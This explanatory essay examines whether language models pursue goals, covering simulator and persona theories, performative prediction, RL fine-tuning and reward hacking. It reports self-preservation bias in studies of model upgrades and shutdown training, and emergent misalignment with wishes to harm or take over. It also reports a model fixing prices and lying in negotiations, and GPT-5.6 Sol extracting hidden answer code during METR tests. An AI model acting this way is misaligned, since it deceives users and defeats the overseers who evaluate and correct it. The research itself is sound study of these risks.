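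Shen and colleagues also compared how much the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their effects, so the order makes no difference, but a language model's answers often change with the order of the examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that language models perform gradient descent in this way. In further tests on LLaMA-7B, Shen and colleagues found that learning from examples in the prompt and training on the same examples changed the model's probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

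Later theory covers more realistic networks but supports a weaker claim. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends a proof that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as certain changes to the block's feed-forward weights. The paper checks this on simple linear problems. The equivalence describes how the prompt changes the output, so a network could satisfy it without searching for anything.

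Some informal evidence also suggests that a large model doesn't rely on one fixed method. The blog post *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* describes giving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model numerical examples from a complicated formula. On about half the samples, the model beat all the standard statistical methods in the comparison, and on the rest it did about as well as a method that looks for similar examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question.

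### Fitting the context and pursuing a goal

Even if large models do learn from their prompts by gradient descent, they may not have goals in any sense that matters for the dispute. An agent chooses an output because of what the output will bring about. In the worked example, gradient descent reduces the error on the pairs in the prompt. It arrives at a slope of 2 because that slope fits (1, 2) and (2, 4), regardless of what happens after the model outputs 6.

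Induction, or working out a rule from examples, is a restricted kind of optimisation because it searches for the description that best fits some data without comparing the consequences of actions. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, and people don't generally worry that it will try to stop them from switching it off. Most concern about inner optimisers is about those that choose actions by their effects on the world.

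It is also doubtful whether the attention layer meets the 2019 definition, which requires a criterion represented inside the system. The layer computes a sum that happens to equal a gradient step on the squared error, but nothing in it represents the squared error as a target that could be swapped for another. For example, a step of 0.2 on the sum of absolute errors would give a slope of 0.6, but the layer would still give 2. By contrast, a chess program that searches through moves can play to lose if someone reverses the sign of its scores.

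The experiments weaken one argument against inner optimisers, that running an optimisation procedure in a forward pass would never be useful enough for a network to learn it. Small transformers did learn to do this. But the experiments provide no evidence that training would make such a procedure select outputs based on their consequences.

### Do hard questions force a search?

One argument for stronger inner optimisers starts from difficult predictions. It comes from a commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a LessWrong post that held that only the characters in a model's text have goals. The commenter argued as follows:

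1. Some questions, such as which move is best in an unfamiliar chess position, are too hard to answer without searching through possibilities.
2. A model that reliably answers them must therefore contain a search.
3. The loss depends only on the model's output, so it doesn't determine what the search is after.
4. The search will probably end up with aims that grew out of habits useful in training, much as human aims grew out of evolution.

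A model might avoid the internal search by writing out its reasoning step by step. The commenter replied that ordinary text often skips the reasoning, so training on it rewards a model for reasoning internally. The commenter also pointed out that the chess program AlphaZero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the network alone plays better than 99% of people.

But AlphaZero may be strong because its network plans internally, or because the network has learned such good rules for judging positions that it doesn't need to plan. If good rules are enough, the argument fails at its first step.

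Prediction also constrains a search more than the third step assumes. Since chess records include blunders, a model that always searched for winning moves would get a high loss. To predict all players well, a model needs a search whose target it can change depending on who is playing and how well. The chess model that learned to estimate players' skill had at least part of what this requires.

The commenter doubted that a network would keep its aims so separate from its abilities. Actors don't take on the values of the characters they play, and similarly, a system clever enough to work out any character's next move might have preferences of its own. But actors have lives and preferences before they get a part. A base model's preferences, if it has any, must come from training that rewards only prediction, and the argument lacks a reason why they would form.

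### Predicting people who think ahead

An older argument raises a similar worry about predicting text written by people with goals. Suppose a politician writes a letter to win over an opponent. Working out what would persuade the opponent helps a model predict the next sentence, but this means reasoning about consequences as the politician does. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require a process like human judgement, "complete with internal motives".

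A good predictor also has to consider different explanations of who wrote a text and why. If some of these explanations are working models of people who reason about consequences, the predictor is searching over reasoners and selecting the ones that predict best, even though each reasoner chooses its words for their effects. In the most worrying case, one of these reasoners has goals of its own, predicts accurately for as long as that keeps it in use, and later writes something that serves those goals instead.

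This argument is strongest for an idealised predictor that can run every possible program. A transformer can do only a limited number of operations per token, so it can't run many complete minds and compare them. It also needs to reproduce the politician's reasoning only where that improves the prediction, and a rough model of what politicians write may provide most of the improvement. Still, the argument doesn't assume that the model has goals at the start, and it describes how a system that only does induction could come to reason about consequences.

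### What training penalises

*No, really, it predicts next tokens* answered both worries by considering how training would affect an aim separate from prediction. If the aim changed the model's output, the predictions would usually get worse, and gradient descent would weaken whatever caused the change. If it never changed the output, it would still need extra machinery that doesn't improve prediction, so training wouldn't favour building it. The model also couldn't gain by trying to steer later text, because the training text is fixed.

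This is a good reason to expect that a separate aim will rarely show on text like the training text, but it is a weaker reason for other text. An aim could match accurate prediction on almost everything in training and differ only on rare inputs, just as looking for red things can give the same results as looking for doors until a blue door appears. The author accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely, arguing that a goal confined to the next prediction is simpler than one about the outside world.

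The author also acknowledged that people's writing contains many attempts to influence what happens next. A model might learn that pattern too broadly and try to influence its own later input. Training would reward this where it happened to match what a writer was doing. The argument applies less well to fine-tuning with human feedback, where the model's own output affects what happens next.

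## If a predictor shows goals, whose goals are they?

In 2019 a LessWrong user gave a small version of GPT-2 the opening of a story based on a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI confined to a computer tries to talk its keeper into letting it out. The narrator has sworn never to release the AI because it might destroy the world. The opening ends with "But then it said:", leaving GPT-2 to write the argument that changes the narrator's mind. In GPT-2's continuation, the AI announces a way to save humanity and adds, "We need to do something," but it never gives a reason to release it. The narrator then takes a few shots at the AI, which turns into a man-eating monster, and a woman appears with a gun and her hands chained to the back of her head.

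An agent in the story talks about saving humanity, but nothing in it suggests that GPT-2 wanted anything. Given a prompt about a lost dog, GPT-2 would have written about different wishes. The LessWrong users were more concerned about a far stronger GPT-2.

### The 2019 dispute

One of them had suggested having a superhuman language model continue the words "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) Another replied, perhaps jokingly, that the model might turn the world into computing hardware to find the answer. The argument was that a system able to answer very hard questions must be good at using resources, and would try to get more of them because they would improve its answers. To answer questions about the world, it would also need a model of the world, which would include the system's own hardware.

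The sceptics replied that using resources is different from acquiring them. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a calculator would have the goal of doing difficult arithmetic. Another compared language models with the chess computer Deep Blue, which looks ahead and picks the move it scores highest, but considers only chess moves. Similarly, a language model considers only which token comes next. It might know a lot about data centres, and even about itself, without using that knowledge to try to get more hardware. This sceptic thought the real disagreement was over whether such a system could be powerful enough to answer the hardest questions.

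The sceptics were right that prediction training doesn't reward acquiring resources. But the comparison with Deep Blue is less reassuring than it looks, because a chess move changes only the board, while a model's tokens can form an email, an order for computer chips or a program. One sceptic accepted that a model without aims could still write down dangerous information, but noted that people have known for decades how to destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons and haven't done it. With GPT-2, a person would have had to read a plan and carry it out, whereas today software often carries out a model's instructions automatically.

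### Characters and the model that writes them

One view is that any goals in a model's text belong to the characters. The researcher janus proposed in 2022 that a model like GPT is a simulator that can produce many different agents without being any of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* illustrates this with a text about a manuscript at Oxford. A person trying to predict the text might phone the librarian to ask what the manuscript says. GPT wouldn't try this, even if it could explain how to make the call.

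The simulator is comparable to the laws of physics, which govern doctors, murderers and rocks without sharing anyone's aims. A base model will write both sides of a quarrel, ruin a villain's plans if the story requires it, and drop a character when the scene ends. We can explain this more simply without imagining an actor inside the model who wants to play every part well. Such an actor might also want easier parts, more practice and protection from being switched off, and the text shows no sign of these wishes.

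*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continued with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To predict this, it had to represent what each of them wanted and what Linda didn't know, but it didn't have to favor either of them for the job.

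*No, really, it predicts next tokens* applies this view to an extreme case. Suppose a model knows that it will be shut down forever unless its next word is "no", but the character it is writing would quote the song "Never Gonna Give You Up". The author expects the model to write the lyric and be shut down. A reader tried something similar with ChatGPT and GPT-4, telling the model to play a Rick Astley fan who answers everything with that song, then threatening to shut it down unless it said "no". It said "no" about two-thirds of the time.

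That result doesn't refute the post. Other readers pointed out that a person threatened with death over something trivial would usually comply, so the most likely character would also say "no". The threat may also have worked as an instruction to ignore the earlier one. This kind of test can distinguish a model's goals from a character's only if the two would produce different words.

### A predictor that knows more than its characters

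The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with a simulator. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Its author can choose 61 and 53 and multiply them to get 3,233. A model that predicts the page from left to right reaches 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict 61. With very large primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring becomes practically impossible.

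Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. A scientist only has to report the result of an experiment, but a model has to predict it. The model also has to predict mistakes that people make without foreseeing them. If it plays one of those people, it will reproduce their mistakes as an actress would, without being equally error-prone. Yudkowsky concluded that a system trained on such a task would be unlikely to think the way people do. If he is right, we may learn little from the characters about how the system that produces them would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

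Many commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Some disagreed with what the post inferred from this, because a task's difficulty depends on how well it has to be done. People can't perfectly predict what they will see next, for example, but they predict it well enough to get around. Another reply quoted janus's definition of a simulator, which includes any model trained to predict such data, so a model can be both a predictor and a simulator.

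Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about ability. If an actor plays a character who finds the best move in a chess game, the skill must be the actor's. But the character may badly want to win while the actor doesn't care. Similarly, a model may be more capable than the character it plays, so the character's mistakes are poor evidence of what the model can do. But this difference in ability doesn't show that the model has aims of its own.

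### When the character can act

A third view is that the distinction makes little practical difference once a character can use tools. A fraudulent email does the same damage whether the wish to deceive belongs to the model or to a character. Astral Codex Ten considers whether a pure simulator might be harmless but a simulated agent might not be. In a test described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profits. It came up with the methods itself, fixing prices with other sellers and lying in negotiations.

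A base model's characters usually don't last long enough to do much. Post-training makes one of them, the assistant, appear in every conversation. *No, really, it predicts next tokens* suggests that this might be dangerous even if post-training doesn't create a new agent, because the same character could pursue a goal across many sessions.

Whose goal it is matters if we want to change it. If developers give the assistant a different character, a goal that belongs to the assistant should disappear, but one that belongs to the model could remain and show up later. Marks and colleagues call the second possibility the shoggoth view, after a popular image of a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. The operating system view is at the other extreme. In this view, the model has no goals of its own and runs the character much as a computer runs a program.

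### Would a predictor make its predictions come true?

The aim of making the world match its predictions seems to fit a predictor especially well. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a LessWrong reference page, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because someone made it. Demski's October 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores this kind of problem with an imaginary prediction machine.

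Theories of the brain make the idea more plausible. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* points out that these theories and the simulator view share many concepts under different names. In active inference, a theory that extends predictive coding to action, the brain can correct a prediction error either by changing the prediction or by moving the body to make it true. A model being trained to predict text can only change its prediction, because the text already exists.

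To see what changes when predictions have effects, imagine a lender that charges people more if a model predicts they will default. Higher charges make default more likely. Let q be the model's forecast and p the share of borrowers who then default, with invented numbers:

p = 0.2 + 0.5q

| Forecast | Borrowers who then default | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.92 |
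| 40% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 60% | 1.12 |

Suppose the model first forecasts a 10% default rate and the lender keeps retraining it on the latest records. Its forecasts rise to 25%, then 32.5%, then 36.25%, and approach 40%, where the forecast matches the actual default rate. At 40%, twice as many people default as would with a forecast of zero. Each round of training only fitted the model to existing records, without selecting for this outcome.

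Now suppose the lender tries various forecasts, waits to see what happens, and trains the model to give the ones with the lowest loss. Of the forecasts in the table, 20% has the lowest loss, even though 30% of the borrowers then default. The model would learn to understate the risk, steering the world towards an outcome that is easier to predict because more borrowers stay solvent.

Researchers call this subject performative prediction. The two kinds of training differ by one term in the gradient:

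dL/dq = ∂L/∂q + (∂L/∂p) × (dp/dq)

The first term is how the loss L changes when the forecast changes and the outcome stays the same. The second is the effect of the forecast on the outcome. Next-token training on existing text uses only the first term, and so does retraining on new records, even though those records reflect earlier forecasts.

Language models already go through something like the repeated retraining, because their text ends up on the web and later models learn from it. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots influences how newer ones behave. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, which found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Warnings about dangerous AI could therefore help produce it, even if no model has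 the goal of making them come true.

A model would learn deliberate steering only if its training rewarded it for how its outputs change later text. An inner optimiser whose objective included future predictions might also try to steer, but prediction training gives little reason to expect one, as the previous section explained.

### What base and post-trained models prefer

Marks and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version in a setting where the assistant's preferences conflict with neutral prediction. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the assistant has to do a harmless calculation about dice or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The user flips the coin and begins to report the result, and the model has to predict the user's next word, heads or tails.

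Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads", which meant the dice problem, a probability of 88% and "tails" only 1%, although a fair coin should give them equal chances. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

The base model's result fits the operating system view and suggests that post-training created the bias. But the researchers chose the tasks according to the preferences of the post-trained Claude, so the result shows only that the base model didn't share those preferences. It may have had others. In the strictest operating system view, the post-trained model is still a pure predictor. Its result is evidence against that view, because the assistant's preferences affected words that weren't the assistant's. The model itself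 may have acquired the preferences, or the assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters the model writes.

Another of their observations points towards the character view. They started a response for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its "secret goal of", and Claude continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. Claude was probably supplying the secret goal that an AI in a story would have. A stated goal is therefore weak evidence of a real one, even when it appears in a model's private reasoning.

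Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models' decisions instead of asking about their goals. They gave 23 leading models the same decision about a software upgrade in two roles, as the current system that the upgrade would replace and as the proposed successor. A model that judged only by performance would make the same recommendation in both roles, but most of the models let their role override performance more than 40% of the time. As the current system, they invented switching costs that they dismissed as the successor.

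A model's preference depended on which AI it was told it was. That fits well with the goal belonging to a character, because the prompt supplied the character, but an agent that really wanted to survive and believed the prompt would behave the same way. The bias was weaker when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model, which is also consistent with both explanations.

Developers can also create such a preference by training on text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on short conversations in which an AI argued against its replacement, for example because it would lose unfinished work. It then tested the models in 36 new situations involving shutdown, replacement or similar threats. The models trained on the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing were the most self-preserving. In one conversation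 that a judge model scored 8 out of 10, the model argued clearly for its survival but did not deceive anyone or refuse to be replaced. The experiment shows that models can learn a wish to survive as a character trait, but not that they acquire it without being trained to express it.

### Emergent misalignment

The most detailed evidence for the character view comes from emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary programming help. The model then began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code.

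Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical code, but this time the explanation was that the user needed insecure examples for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, so learning to write the code can't have made the first model hostile.

Marks and colleagues' explanation is that training teaches a model what kind of character the assistant is. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant slips insecure code into its answer half the time, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 0.5% of the time. After one example, Bayes' rule gives

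P(malicious | insecure code) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.50

A second example raises the probability to about 99%. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would provide it, and the probability stays at 1%. These numbers are invented, and gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation. But the explanation also covers stranger cases. When researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned bird names, it began to give the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

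If this is right, the malicious character should exist in the model before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by finding a small set of directions in the model's internal vectors that four unrelated kinds of harmful training had in common. Removing these directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, which had received no harmful training, caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its behaviour on the test.

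This is strong causal evidence that the fine-tuning drew on something the model already had. But the model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that this came from prediction training. Other results suggest that at least part of it did. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, which controlled emergent misalignment and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a pre-trained model's internal response to a test question helped predict how misaligned its answer would be after narrow fine-tuning.

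*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. By strengthening individual features, the researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models. They could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. But training on text with a relevant meaning was not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a model, also mattered, and a simple inference about character doesn't explain why.

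The changed character may also appear only in some situations. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that some remedies hid the misalignment from general tests but left it in place for prompts that resembled the harmful training. *Knowingly Wrong* also reports another explanation for why the change is broad, which is that a general shift is easier to learn in training than a narrow one. This explanation is compatible with the character view but doesn't depend on it.

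Together these results favour the idea that a model's apparent malice comes from a character it can represent. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because a separate mind playing the assistant would also change its performance if it learned that the assistant was malicious.

### How far the character account goes

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly adopted a version of the character view in *The persona selection model*, which mentions that Claude once promised to bring staff their snacks itself, dressed in a blazer and tie. Nobody would train an AI to say that it wears a blazer, but a model that bases its assistant on human characters might well say so.

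In the longer version, Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They describe how a system could deceive people without any character having that goal. Suppose a base model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob when asked about those Olympics, and Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know.

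Marks and colleagues call this possibility the router view, because a simple mechanism chooses which character answers. If developers trained a model to keep people talking, the mechanism could learn to choose whichever character each user found most engaging. Studying any one character wouldn't reveal that aim. The researchers think much more post-training could give goals outside the characters more opportunity to develop, although they hadn't noticed their account becoming less reliable as post-training grew during 2025.

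## What changes when a model is trained on results?

Next-token prediction trains a model to predict text that somebody wrote, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to produce text that scores well, even if nobody would have written it. The score may come from people comparing answers, from a second network trained to imitate their judgements, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right.

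Both methods change the weights by gradient descent. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the training program compares their scores. The two kinds of update are then

prediction: gradient of log p(real text)

reinforcement learning: (score − average score) × gradient of log p(model's own text)

Training makes responses that score above the average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If all the responses score the same, their probabilities don't change.

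Prediction training never rewards a token for what it leads to. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own tokens, and the score usually comes at the end. Training can therefore strengthen an early choice, such as checking a calculation, because of the result it led to. This is closer to rewarding the pursuit of a goal, although training equally strengthens a habit that happens to score well.

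### How a rare trick becomes common

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises the average of

R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the score of a response, ρ is the probability the base model gives it, π is the probability the trained model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

π = ρ × exp(r / β) / Z

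Each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a base model uses some unwanted trick in 1% of its responses. The scoring program gives the trick 1 and everything else 0, and β is 0.2. Then

trick: 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 0.01 × 148 = 1.48

everything else: 0.99 × e⁰ = 0.99

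new probability of the trick = 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99) ≈ 0.60

Training raises the trick from 1% of responses to 60%, where the penalty stops it from rising further. With β at 0.2, the penalty on the trick at that point is 0.2 × ln(0.60/0.01), or about 0.82, which leaves 0.18 of its reward. The other responses earn no reward, but they get a bonus of 0.18 because they have become less probable than in the base model. The trick and the other responses are then worth the same. With β at 0.1 the trick would rise above 99%, and with β at 1 it would stay below 3%.

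The rule can only multiply the probability a response already has under the base model. If the base model had used the trick once in a billion responses, the same reward would raise it to about once in seven million.

### GPT-2 trained on people's ratings

OpenAI tried this kind of training on GPT-2 within months of announcing the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the 774-million-parameter version. Paid labellers read four continuations of a text and picked the best. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

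This worked with little data for simple matters of style. After training on 5,000 choices, GPT-2 could continue a passage of fiction more cheerfully or more vividly, and labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time.

The penalty was essential. In one experiment, a program trained to recognise favourable product reviews scored GPT-2's output. Without the penalty, GPT-2 produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which evidently scored well but meant nothing.

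Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for summarising Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles, but the trained model became what they called a "smart copier".

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often it copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Labellers preferred it to a person's summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred it to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
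| Accurate summaries before this training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries after it | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The labellers' instructions were to mark down inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. The original GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and its copied summaries were usually accurate, so the ratings reinforced copying. After the training, 78% of its news summaries began with the article's first three words, up from 10% before. The process is the same as in the example of the trick, but copying was much more common to begin with.

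Labellers preferred GPT-2's copied summaries to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true, so copied summaries were easy to approve. GPT-2 had learned to produce summaries that passed the labellers' check, but these weren't quite what the researchers wanted.

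Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. GPT-2's copying was a mild case, because copied sentences were usually true, unlike many of its own paraphrases. But it is the clearest case of GPT-2 scoring well by unintended means. Prediction alone did not produce it, since GPT-2 copied only occasionally until training on ratings made copying its main method.

The starting point also mattered. When the researchers first trained GPT-2 to predict human-written summaries and then trained it on the ratings, it copied whole sentences just 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. These summaries were less accurate, and labellers liked them less.

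In another run, GPT-2 was learning to write cheerful text when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. With the reward reversed, GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was not sexual. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the training had finished.

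Learning to predict text gave GPT-2 its fluency and its ability to write explicit text, but the reward determined which kind of text it wrote. A single wrong sign was enough to reverse this. It would be odd to conclude that GPT-2 had wanted to write explicit text all along, or that it had wanted to write cheerful text before the error.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

The rule of multiplication suggests that reinforcement learning selects among abilities the base model already has. In the Gemma experiments on planning, post-training also seemed to help the model pick among plans it already had. But the models that now solve hard mathematics problems have had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-2, mostly with automatic checks of the final answer. Many people assumed that such models discover new methods by trial and error, as Go-playing programs did.

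Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually seem unable to solve it if tested once, but it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

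Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. The model is much more reliable on average, since its success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But it can now solve only one of the two problems, so its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from 99% to 50%.

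Yue and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The table shows how one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, changed as it was trained on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
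| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all the improvement in the model's single attempts at new problems came in the first 150 training steps. After that, the model kept getting better at the problems it was training on, but the range of new problems it could solve at all shrank.

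On a set of 30 hard competition problems, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. For most of these that the base model had solved, they found at least one valid solution. In one problem, Qwen2.5-7B had to work out how many residents of a town owned four particular things. It arrived at a negative number, noted that this was impossible, and started again. A second approach also failed, and a third gave the correct answer, 73. The researchers had picked this solution from 2,048 attempts, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a base model can produce self-correction that people often credit to reinforcement learning.

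Training on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, let a model solve more problems at every number of attempts. Distillation is still next-token prediction, applied to better text, so in this comparison prediction widened a model's abilities and reinforcement learning didn't. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from prediction, because the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through reinforcement learning before it wrote the solutions.

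### Objections to the selection view

Yue and colleagues' more detailed results don't always support their claim that base models solve more problems when the number of attempts is large. They compared six methods of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. With 256 attempts at new problems like those in training, three of the six solved slightly more than the base model. All six solved more on another, easier set, but the base model already solved 96% of that set, which left little room for a difference. The loss of range seems to depend on the method and the length of training.

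*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side. A curriculum is a planned order of training, usually from easy problems to hard ones. It could help because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the training program samples eight, all eight will almost certainly fail. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on the hard problem to one in 100, and the model could then start to learn from it.

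Yue and colleagues expected that better exploration could change the result. They thought a language model can write so many different responses that it rarely finds a good one that differs much from what the base model would write. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 during training helped slightly. They also suggested training in which a model acts, sees what happens and tries again, but their experiments didn't include this.

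There is a further difficulty with the word "ability". Suppose that a task takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time:

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The base model could already do every step, so this is selection. But 256 attempts by the base model would almost never produce a complete solution, so completing the task would count as a new ability under pass@k, as it would for anyone who wants the task done. The difference between creating and selecting an ability therefore gets less clear as tasks get longer, and recent models have improved most on long tasks.

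### Rewarding the reasoning behind a prediction

*Reinforcement Pre-Training*, by Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), combined the two kinds of training. The model reads the beginning of a real text, writes out some reasoning, and then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts for each beginning, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct predictions.

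The researchers used a model with 14 billion parameters and the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They left out tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest of the remaining tokens, the original model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it was right 23.8% of the time when it reasoned first. Most of the jump from 1.4% probably came from learning how to do an unfamiliar exercise, so the gain over direct prediction, from 20.4% to 23.8%, is more informative.

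Dong and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same text by ordinary next-token prediction. The original model scored 51.2% on separate test questions. The version given more ordinary training scored 10.7%, and the version given the new training scored 56.3%. The drop may have occurred because people's written solutions leave out most of their thinking, so a model that imitates them more closely stops writing out its own.

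This method shares features with both signals. The text still determines the right answer, so the model can't earn a reward by changing what comes next. But the model generates the reasoning itself, and training selects that reasoning by its result, even if the result is only a correct prediction.

Training on a reward also changes how a model learns to handle uncertainty. For the writers from Athens, the usual loss is lowest when the model gives "Greek" a probability of 3/4 and "English" 1/4. A model that guesses in those proportions is right 62.5% of the time, but one that always guesses "Greek" is right 75% of the time, so the reward favours giving the same answer every time. The same text can therefore train a model to match how often people write each answer or to pick the answer most likely to count as correct.

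The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model learned this way from the start. The researchers began with a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and they used only mathematical text.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Reward hacking is older than language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that played a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets over and over, without finishing the race. In recent models, reward hacking has become common enough to interfere with measuring what they can do.

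METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results, METR calculates the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

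In June, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
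|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success gives credit for an ability the task wasn't meant to measure. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data from several of the longest tasks. METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

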